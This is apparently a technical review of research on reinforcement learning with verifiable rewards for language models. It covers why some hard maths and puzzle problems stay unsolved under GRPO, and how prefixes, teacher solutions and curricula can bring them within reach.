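The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the most striking result, because the model had almost never solved such problems and did not practise them in the 11-to-14 run. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress. The lack of improvement on familiar problems is less informative, because the starting model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts and pass@128 had almost no room to rise.

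In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many word problems about schools the model saw before GRPO. Pretraining included problems about zoos that took up to 20 operations, but the school problems took only two. GRPO then trained the model equally on both settings, using problems that took 2 to 20 operations. When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, GRPO did not teach the model to solve longer ones, but when they made up 1%, it learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations. Apparently, the model could combine the basic steps once it knew them in the new setting.

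The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. It came to 100 million tokens, one for every parameter in the model. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school examples in pretraining covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, even if GRPO included no school problems.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GRPO with mid-training, which here means further training on written solutions before GRPO, and gave every combination the same total computing budget. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, single-attempt accuracy was highest when mid-training took 80% of the budget and GRPO 20%. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split did better. Mid-training shares distillation's drawback of needing correct solutions to the harder problems, although a program could generate them in this experiment.

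These are toy models that handle only one kind of problem and have a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. In this setting, a harder problem is a longer chain of familiar steps, so a model that can keep track of 14 steps already has much of what it needs for 20. But a hard competition problem may need an idea that never appears in easier ones. Its difficulty is also harder to measure, because developers can't count the operations in advance and have to estimate the success rate from many rollouts.

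### Gains and losses from hard problems

Training on hard problems can also make a model forget easier ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) links this to primacy bias, the tendency of what a network learned first to dominate what it learns later. The evidence comes from an image-classification experiment and separate tests on language models.

The image experiment began with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a deliberately unbalanced set. The most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest less than 3%. GRPO then trained the network further, with a reward for the correct label. Coverage fell when the GRPO data contained mostly common digits or an even mix. With mostly rare digits, coverage rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that began GRPO with random weights did not lose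 coverage in this way, which suggests that the earlier training was responsible. But the network only has to choose among ten labels, so this is at most an analogy for reasoning in a language model.

For the language-model tests, Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. They first trained the model on the whole set, discarded the problems the trained model never solved, and sorted the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained new copies of the original model on different parts of the data for 512 steps. The table shows pass@128.

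| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems mostly preserved coverage, while the other two runs lost about five points on Minerva. The gains over the base model are tiny, with a difference of one problem on MATH-500, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. With Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard problems again did better than training on the full set, but coverage fell below the base model's on two of the three benchmarks. The hard set left out every problem that the first trained model could not solve, so the results do not cover problems that stay out of reach.

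The stronger evidence for extension comes from problems that the base model had never solved. As training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, pass@128 on these problems kept rising, while overall coverage and average accuracy fell. The base model would also solve some of them in a fresh set of 128 attempts, but this can't easily explain a steady rise during training. The model seems to have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others.

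Nguyen and colleagues think this explains the conflicting results on RLVR. A model has little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles, so its gains outweigh what it forgets. It can already solve many of the problems on mathematics benchmarks, where forgetting hides the gains. The counts by Wu and colleagues fit this account, since most of the problems that ProRL's second version learned to solve were outside mathematics.

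When the training data mixed easy and hard problems, most of the improvement was on the easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias and argue that RLVR keeps a model close to its starting point. For four RLVR-trained models, a linear approximation around the starting model almost reproduced the trained model's outputs, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. But small gradients could explain the slow progress on hard problems without primacy bias. The gradient shrinks as the success rate approaches zero, and the researchers measured smaller gradients on the harder sets. Easy problems may also interfere with learning hard ones in the same run.

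### Which problems get the updates?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through MATH, with eight attempts per problem, and measured how the updates were divided among problems. Even in the first pass, most updates went to problems that the model had solved at least once. The share going to problems it had solved seven or eight times rose from 16.0% to 64.3% during training.

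A model that solves a problem in 1/8 of its attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but can hardly raise its pass@256 on the problem. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

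Updates on problems the model solves at least once can still extend its reach. A model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem will occasionally solve it in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 23%, so reinforcing that rare success could noticeably improve coverage.

In another test, the researchers restricted updates to problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks, while problems with more successes tended to lower it. The model could learn from problems with no successes because the updates scored each rollout +1 or −1 without subtracting the group average, so all eight failures were made less likely. This may have helped by reducing the probability of the model's most common wrong answers, which would make other attempts more likely.

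Chen and colleagues propose weighting each problem by how much it might still add to coverage. With their settings, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 after no successes in eight attempts, 2.1 after one, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three. Problems with four or more successes get no update. On three benchmarks, the method's pass@256 matched the base model's or rose slightly, while GRPO's fell below it. On AIME 2025, the method's pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding GRPO's losses in pass@256. The trade-off was a lower single-attempt score than GRPO's, for example 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench.

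### How far does difficulty explain the conflicting results?

Differences in difficulty explain much of the disagreement between the sharpening and extension results. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage grew when they trained a model on nested functions it could already sometimes evaluate. Sun and colleagues' model made no progress on a new family of puzzles until it could earn partial credit. On familiar mathematics benchmarks, many updates go to problems the model can already solve, and forgetting can outweigh any gains.

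But the training run by Yue and colleagues doesn't fit the simple rule that practice at the edge of competence extends a model's abilities. Their base model succeeded in 9.9% of its attempts at the training problems, and solved 67.2% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. An average of 9.9% means that at most a fifth of the problems had a success rate of 50% or more, so at least 47% were problems that the model usually failed but could solve within 256 attempts. Coverage fell during training, even though about a third of the problems were still unsolved and it had room to rise. Some early failures may have been formatting errors, which would make those problems easier than they appeared, and eight rollouts would often have produced no correct answer to the hardest problems.

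What the problems have in common may matter as much as their difficulty. A single method works for a whole family of problems in the arithmetic problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, the functions of Yuan and colleagues, and the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, so a success on one problem helps with many others. Competition problems need many different methods, so learning to solve one may help little with the next. Developers can use the success rate to estimate whether a problem will give a training signal, but it is a poor guide to how many other problems that signal will help the model solve.

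## Why do some problems stay unlearned even when the model sometimes solves them?

GRPO gets a signal from a problem once some attempts succeed, but the model may still not learn to solve it reliably. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports many problems that a model solved occasionally during training but still almost always failed at the end.

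They trained three small models on mathematics problems, three times each, using GRPO with dynamic sampling and eight rollouts per problem. A problem counted as hard if the starting model's success rate was below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still had a success rate below 10%, estimated from 32 attempts, when accuracy on separate validation problems stopped rising. The table gives percentages of the hard problems, and the last column is the remainder.

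| Starting model | Unlearnable in all three runs | Learned in all three runs | No correct rollout in at least one run | Result differed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

"Unlearnable" is a strong word for this definition, since a problem whose success rate rose from 1% to 9% would qualify.

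### Slow learning rather than none

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest model five times and tracked its progress on the problems that Chen and colleagues had labelled. The model improved slowly on the unlearnable problems, with average reward rising by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 points on the learned problems and 38.0 on the easy ones.

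The way the problems were selected may explain why the original curves looked flatter. Chen and colleagues picked these problems because their success rates stayed low in three particular runs, and some of those low rates were probably due to bad luck that new runs wouldn't repeat. The new runs also limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, so their exact success rates may not apply to the original set-up.

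The list of unlearnable problems is much less stable than the average result. Chakma and colleagues started from 292 problems that the model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. When they dropped every problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, 74 remained. When they dropped only those that earned no reward in all five, 228 remained. The first rule removed 218 problems, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Even for an unchanged model, two evaluations with 32 attempts per problem produced lists of hard problems that overlapped by only 80%. Slow learning is therefore well supported for the group, but the "unlearnable" label is not a reliable guide to any one problem.

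### Too few successes, clipping and the KL penalty

A shortage of correct rollouts does not seem to fully explain why some problems stay unlearned. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on exactly one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing an earlier correct rollout when the new sample had none. The model learned the learnable problems more slowly, but it still did better on them than on the unlearnable ones. In another run, they trained only on the unlearnable problems with groups of 64 rollouts, and the average reward hardly rose even after many passes through the data.

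They also fine-tuned the 0.5B model on 800 correct solutions from a 7B model, including 200 to unlearnable problems. Its success rate rose on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones. Fine-tuning doesn't require the model to find a solution first, so a shortage of successes can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues ran RLVR for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems did rise sharply, but validation accuracy fell, which suggests that the model was memorising those problems.

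Chakma and colleagues counted how often each problem contributed to an update. Unlearnable problems contributed an average of 2.1 times per run, learned ones 3.1 times and easy ones 5.3 times. With so few contributions per problem, much of the improvement on any problem probably came from training on others. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems in this count contributed at least as often as the average learned problem, and the model still improved on them slowly.

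Loosening the clipping or removing the KL penalty, which both limit how far training moves the model, made no difference. These limits could block learning if the correct solutions were very unusual for the model, but the starting model gave correct solutions to unlearnable problems about the same probability as those to other problems. Clipping also affected all the groups about equally. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't shrink the updates either. Chakma and colleagues found that it gave unlearnable problems about 17% more weight than easy ones when they contributed at all.

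Chen and colleagues also considered whether wrong rollouts cancel the effect of correct ones that share some of the same steps. They compared the gradients of the two kinds of rollout and found no evidence of cancellation on unlearnable problems. The comparison rules out cancellation only if the measured gradients include the sign of each rollout's advantage. Without the sign, similar gradients would mean that the updates from rewarding the correct rollout and penalising the wrong one cancel.

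### Gradient similarity

After rejecting these explanations, Chen and colleagues looked at how training on one problem affects another. A problem's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make its correct solutions more probable. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the similarity is high, a small update that helps with one problem also helps with the other.

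For 100 problems in each group, the researchers took 1,000 rollouts from the starting model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradients for easy problems had similarities above 0.7 with one another. The gradients for unlearnable problems were much less similar to those of the other groups and to one another.

A simple calculation shows why such outliers gain little from the rest of the data. Each update in these runs averaged the gradients of 64 problems. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and one problem has similarity c with each of the other 63. Compared with a step of the same size on that problem alone, the averaged update helps it by a factor of

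(1 + 63c) / 64.

This is 0.70 when c is 0.7, 0.11 when c is 0.1, and 0.016 when c is zero. A problem with c near zero depends almost entirely on its own small share of the update. Training on the unlearnable problems alone doesn't remove this disadvantage, because they have little in common.

However, part of the measured difference comes from noise. A gradient averaged over few rollouts is noisy, which lowers the measured similarity even between problems whose true gradients are similar. When Chakma and colleagues took 200 rollouts per problem, the median unlearnable problem had eight correct ones and the median easy problem had 65. The gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. When they used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 1.9.

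Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had 11 correct rollouts, and these were probably the easier ones, so the full group might show a larger difference. Chen and colleagues took five times as many rollouts, so noise should also have affected their results less. Similarity does appear to be lower for unlearnable problems, though by less than the uncorrected comparison suggests.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

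The model's correct answers to unlearnable problems often came from bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning behind correct answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, the reasoning scored lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap grew as training went on.

In one problem, a babysitter earns $1 for the first hour, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, and then the cycle starts again. How much does the babysitter earn in 39 hours? The model added up the first eight hours and got $22 instead of $24. It then added $11 twice for no good reason, multiplied the total of $44 by 3, and arrived at $132, which is correct. The verifier gave this response full marks, so GRPO would make its mistakes more probable. (CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, would not count it as a success.)

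Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has a flawed internal representation of these problems. A simpler possibility is that the model often couldn't solve them and sometimes guessed the right answer. This would also help explain the low gradient similarity, because flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer has little in common with sound solutions to other problems. But luck in the model's own rollouts can't explain why fine-tuning on the 7B model's solutions failed. Either some of those solutions were also unsound, or the small model needed more than a few examples to learn the methods.

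### More data, curricula and mid-training

If the unlearnable problems have too little in common with the rest of the data, adding related problems might help. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each unlearnable one and break the original into smaller subproblems. One original problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies

x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379²,

and a variant replaces 379 with 991. The same idea solves both, because the left side always equals (x² + 3x + 1)². The answers are 18 and 30. Yet the gradient similarity between this problem and its variants was only 0.30.

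The model learned the subproblems faster than the original learnable problems, but this barely helped with the unlearnable ones, whose reward rose slightly after 60 steps. By then, pass@16 on the validation problems had been falling for some time, so the model was probably overfitting. The small model did not seem to treat the variants as the same kind of problem, although they look like ideal practice to a person.

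A curriculum didn't help either. The researchers first trained the model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving, then trained it on a mix of those problems and an equal number from the first stage. The model learned the unlearnable problems no better than in ordinary training, its reasoning on them did not improve, and validation accuracy dropped after the switch.

Mid-training gave more encouraging results. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with two versions that other researchers had trained on another 20 billion tokens. In both versions, hard problems had higher gradient similarity with a sample of 500 training problems. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models learned more of the hard problems under RLVR. The mid-trained models may also have produced more correct rollouts, which would raise the measured similarity by reducing noise.

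### Can training remove a correct method?

A model might also start with a correct method and lose it because the method helps with few other problems. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, derive this possibility from the way gradients overlap. They give each response i a fitness f_i, the average push it receives from updates on all the training problems. If q_i is the response's share of the probability within a group of similar responses, each step changes that share by about

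η·q_i·(f_i − f̄),

where η is the learning rate and f̄ is the group's average fitness. The same reasoning applies to competing methods. Suppose two correct methods each have half the probability, and both get a push of 0.2 from the problem itself. The first also works on many other problems, which add another 0.6. The average is then 0.5, so the first method's share grows and the second's shrinks, even though both give the right answer.

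Huang and colleagues make this point in a remark on their equation. Their benchmark results do not test it directly, because the benchmarks measure accuracy, not what happens to specialised methods. They did check one premise, using correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for competition problems. Solutions to the same problem had gradients that reinforced each other when they used the same method, and weakly related or opposing gradients when they used different methods.

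Huang and colleagues also claim that RLVR concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, and that this eventually makes accuracy collapse. Their derivation is seriously flawed because its two proofs use incompatible estimates of a single training step. For a response of L tokens, the relative change in its probability is of order ηL² in the first proof and of order η in the second. With 1,000 tokens, the estimates differ by a factor of a million. As a result, the first theorem implies that one strategy takes over within fewer steps than there are tokens in a typical response, while the proof of the second assumes that the policy hardly changes over the same period. Huang and colleagues treat this contradiction as the cause of collapse rather than as an error in the derivation.

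The experiments give better evidence of a problem late in training, because accuracy rose and then fell abruptly in several runs with GRPO and its variants. Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, gives the model four suggested methods for each training problem and adds a penalty if the correct solutions from one method gain probability faster than those from the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning and at most 43.3% with the other algorithms. Using the suggestions without the penalty also gave at most 43.3%, so balancing the methods seems to matter. The gain is equivalent to four of the 30 problems, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was only one.

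Response length could explain part of this result. Qwen3-4B had at most 8,192 tokens for each AIME problem and 4,096 for other tests. In one example, a collapsed model reached the correct answer several times but kept reworking the problem instead of stopping. A token limit would make such a response count as a failure even though the model still had a working method.

Competition from other problems is also a poor explanation for why some stay unlearned. Chen and colleagues removed the easy and learnable problems in one run, and the reward on the unlearnable ones still hardly rose. They also found that wrong rollouts from the rest of the data interfered no more with unlearnable problems than with learnable ones. Training can make correct methods rarer, as Zhou and Li saw with Countdown, but the model may never have had a dependable method for most unlearnable problems.

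### Larger models and other subjects

The unlearnability study used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Chakma and colleagues retrained only the smallest. Qwen2.5-3B had a smaller share of unlearnable problems, but each model trained on a different set of problems, so this doesn't show that the effect fades with size. A larger model would also find many of these problems easy, and the definition would then cover harder ones instead.

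If lucky answers are the main cause, the kind of verifier may matter more than model size, and slow learning should be less common in programming and formal proof, where lucky answers are rare. If the cause is instead that the model cannot connect a problem with what it already knows, slow learning should appear there too. Repeating the replay and fine-tuning tests in those subjects with a much larger model would help separate the two explanations.

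## How can a problem be brought within reach?

GRPO can't start learning a problem from failures alone, so information about the solution has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have tried getting it from easier problems, the start of a known solution, a stronger model's solutions, and enough extra attempts for the model to find a solution itself. Changing the algorithm without adding information has mostly failed.

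### Changing only the algorithm

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried three such changes on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts:

- **An entropy bonus**, which encourages varied output, made hardly any more problems solvable in eight attempts than ordinary GRPO did, and the model's output became more and more random.
- **Looser clipping** lets a rare correct rollout change the model more. This also made the output more random without making more problems solvable. Qu and colleagues think that a single update takes probability from the model's usual tokens but is too small to make the whole correct solution likely.
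- **A pass@k objective** rewards the model for getting at least one of k rollouts right. Larger values of k made results worse, both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once.

The formula for the pass@k objective helps explain the third failure. A wrong rollout gets some credit when another rollout in its group is right. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. With k = 4, each wrong rollout gets 3/7 of the correct one's credit. With k = 8, all eight get the same credit, so even the correct one provides no signal. If all eight fail, none gets any credit, whatever k is.

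*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests other remedies on a simple search task. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of length ten, and its success rate stayed at zero after training with any of four algorithms.

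One of the four was VinePPO, which evaluates each step of a solution by restarting from just before and just after it. The step gets credit if restarts from after it succeed more often than restarts from before it. When every restart fails, both success rates are zero and no step gets credit. With DELTA's partial credit, failed programs could still receive different scores.

A related method has a different model do the restarts. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this with helper models that could solve about 65% or 85% of the graphs, so at least half the steps got nonzero scores. The trained model still solved nothing, and its responses often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the trained model. Nonzero scores are evidently not enough if they reward steps that the model can't build on.

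### Easier problems

Changing the training data worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large graphs with an equal number of smaller ones, which had five branches of length five and which the model could sometimes solve. A simple variant of GRPO then reached about 85% on the large graphs. Training only on the smaller graphs was enough to reach about 65%.

Other easy graphs did not help. After practising on graphs with two branches, the model often checked only two branches of a large graph before answering. When the practice graphs had branches of length two, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward stuck near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the data. Mixing all three easy types with the large graphs did work, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which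 type will help.

*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar benefit on Sudoku puzzles presented as images. When a model trained directly on the hardest puzzles, 99.7% of its groups had zero variance, and larger groups did not fix this. When the model trained on two easier sets first, the share was 54.7%.

*Question Begets Question* (2026) describes a method that generates new training problems from existing ones. In competition mathematics, its results depended on how often the model could already solve the existing problems. When the method started from problems the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, test accuracy rose to 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for GRPO on the original problems. When it started from problems the model solved only one to seven times, there was almost no improvement.

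Qu and colleagues found that easy problems can limit progress on hard ones. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose quickly at first, but levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a success rate of about 60% worked even worse.

They explain this by ray interference, an idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning. When one model learns several tasks, updates favour the tasks on which it already earns rewards, and this can hold back the others. To see the effect in isolation, they trained the model on just two problems, one easy and one hard:

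- With only the hard problem, the model earned nothing until a chance success, then learned quickly.
- With an unrelated easy problem added, it mastered the easy one quickly but took much longer to learn the hard one than with no easy problem at all.
- With a related easy problem, the interference was weaker. (*POPE* is inconsistent about whether the related problem slightly sped up learning or still slowed it down.)
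- With a version of the hard problem that included the start of its solution, the model learned the original hard problem fastest.

The size of the gradients may explain why this happens. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, is 0.21 for an easy problem with p = 0.3 and about 0.001 for a hard one with p = 0.001. Other things being equal, the easy problem therefore has about 200 times the weight. Its updates also change the parameters that the hard problem depends on. If those updates make the model's responses less varied, the first success on the hard problem may take longer.

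Interference may not explain the whole effect in the larger mixtures, because adding easy problems also leaves a smaller share of training for the hard ones. The two-problem experiment is better evidence of interference, because Qu and colleagues also compared progress by the number of rollouts spent on the hard problem.

The graph and mathematics results are compatible, because all the graphs share one solution method and competition problems usually don't.

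### The start of a known solution

Qu and colleagues' method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), uses a human-written solution to each hard problem. They try longer and longer prefixes (opening sections) of the solution until the model completes one correctly, then add that prefix to the prompt. They also instruct the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. Training on hard problems is split evenly between these guided versions and the originals. GRPO trains the model only on the text it writes, not on the human-written solution.

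The table gives results without guidance. The hard problems are the training problems themselves. HMMT is a competition usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
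| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone produced most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, and guidance added only two more points. Guidance had a larger effect on the number of problems solved within 16 attempts, and it prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems. The HMMT gain shows that the model did more than memorise answers to its training problems.

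The results are weaker evidence that training extended the model's reach. When the researchers retested the untrained model, it solved 7.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, so some were already within reach. The comparisons stop at 32 attempts, so they don't show how many the untrained model would solve with several hundred.

Training the model to imitate the same human solutions lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between human solutions, which are usually short and polished, and the model's normal reasoning, which is long and includes checks and restarts.

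### Why does the improvement carry over to the unaided problem?

Practice at finishing a solution wouldn't by itself teach a model how to start one. Suppose a problem needs one key idea, which the model finds in one of 10,000 attempts, and the model then completes the solution 30% of the time. It succeeds in 3 of 100,000 attempts. If guided practice raises the completion rate to 90%, the model still succeeds in only 9 of 100,000 unaided attempts. For a large improvement, it also has to find the idea more often.

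Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning models often restate and recheck earlier steps. In a guided rollout, the model may write out the supplied idea again or return to an earlier point in the problem. GRPO trains on this text because the model wrote it, so a successful rollout can make the idea more likely to appear in unguided attempts too. More generally, guided and unguided attempts pass through similar stages of reasoning, and what the model learns in them applies to both.

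To test this, they changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating or mentioning any of the partial solution. The model then solved more of the guided problems, but fewer of the original ones within 32 attempts. This supports the explanation, although the instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found the same carry-over when they trained only on problems with a prefix. Accuracy on the original problems still rose, though more slowly when the prefixes were very long. On one problem, the model moved away from the method it saw in the prefixes. It initually used a theorem from them in nearly 90% of its responses, but during training it used that theorem less and turned to another approach, which had appeared in under 2% of responses at the start. Its attempts without a prefix changed in the same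 way.

Supplied text also helps more when it is closely related to the problem. Setlur and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem while showing it a second problem with a full solution. When the same strategy solved both, the model reached 63% at pass@4 on the first problem and 60% on the second, which it had only seen as an example. Training on the first problem alone gave 18%, and adding an unrelated example brought no such gain.

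### Withdrawing the help gradually

Another way to reach the unaided problem is to shorten the prefix as the model improves. Suppose a solution needs 20 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. Random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the first 19 decisions are given, it succeeds half the time. After the model has learned the last decision, the trainer can withhold the last two, and the model again succeeds half the time. If one success is enough to learn each decision, working backwards takes about 40 attempts in total.

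*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the prefix length to keep the average success rate p near 0.5, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest. Every ten training steps, the program compares the recent success rate with this target. If a 60% prefix gave a success rate of 0.6 and a 55% prefix gave 0.4, linear interpolation gives 57.5% as the next length to try. Harder problems get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones. During the last fifth of training, the limit on prefix length falls to zero.

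With the same amount of computation for each training run, Qwen3-1.7B reached the following accuracy on unseen hard mathematics problems:

| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% |
| Adaptive prefixes | 48.2% |

The share of problems solved within 16 attempts also rose, from 35.1% with GRPO to 56.3% with adaptive prefixes. The gain in single-attempt accuracy over GRPO was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. These comparisons leave out the computation needed to measure the problems' difficulty beforehand.

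Beliaev also reports that the trained model solved about 17% of the problems that the starting model had failed in 16 attempts. This is weak evidence that training extended the model's reach, because 16 failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. The model had also seen parts of the solutions to many of these problems in training.

### Solutions from a stronger model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a stronger model's solutions only near the limit of what the smaller model can solve. They call their method boundary-aware curriculum RL. It has three steps:

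1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, in three separate runs. The average position of the first correct answer places the problem in one of five groups, from solved on the first attempt to not solved within 256.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems, some that took the smaller model more than 32 attempts and some that it did not solve in 256. The smaller model imitates these solutions in a short round of fine-tuning.
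3. GRPO then trains it on a range of problems that includes the hardest group but usually also some it can already solve.

Cai and colleagues repeated the process three times, so each model received between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

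They also count 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, and report that the trained model solved 226 of them. In about 38 cases, the base model solved a problem that the trained model didn't, so chance alone can't explain the gain. However, the total of 538 may be too high, because one model's pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, while the count includes 86 for that model.

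Some of the gain may come from learning to finish answers or format them properly. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of MATH-500 in one attempt, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 15%. These low scores from newer reasoning models suggest that the test set-up cut off or rejected many of their answers.

This experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from the teacher. The researchers compared the full method with the base model and ordinary RLVR, but not with a model that only imitated the teacher's solutions.

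In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) selected 128 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all of 64 attempts, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a step-by-step solution to each. Showing the smaller model part of the solution often made a problem solvable. The table covers all 147 problems from which they chose the 128.

| Share of the solution shown | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
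| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

One training method shows the model a random number of solution steps each time it visits a problem, from zero up to a maximum that starts at the full solution. If at least half the rollouts succeed with fewer steps than the maximum, the maximum drops to that number and never rises again. With a ten-step solution, the model at first works without help in one of 11 visits on average. Once the maximum has dropped to four steps, it works without help in one of five.

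Fine-tuning on the full solutions raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks by 3.0 points, while RL with the same problems and solutions raised it by 10.5 points. But RL used far more computation, about 1.2 million rollouts, so the difference isn't entirely due to how each method used the solutions.

The teacher was also essential to the gains on hard problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of those it had failed 64 times beforehand. On 90 AIME problems, pass@256 was 57.8% for the base model, 60.0% after ordinary GRPO and 70.0% after RL with teacher solutions. The teacher supplied information that the smaller model couldn't find in a reasonable number of attempts, and through RL the model learned to use it without help.

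Imitation can bring a problem within reach without RL, as it did for the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison. But with only 128 solutions, as Zhu and Han had, using them as hints during RL seems to work better than imitating them.

### When nobody has a solution

If no person or stronger model can solve a problem, prefixes and teacher solutions aren't available at the start. The model can still find a first solution itself if it makes enough attempts. With a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about three times as many. At a rate of one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 attempts. At one in a million, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates an average of 10 billion tokens to get one correct solution.

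Ordinary GRPO would use that success for one update and then discard it, but Setlur and colleagues save it. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all of 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had a correct solution to each. They then trained the model on the original problems and on versions that included the first 40% to 80% of the saved solution. Even counting the initial sampling, this needed about half as much computation as fine-tuning on the saved solutions and then running RL. The method makes rare successes common, but it needs a correct solution to start from, so it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

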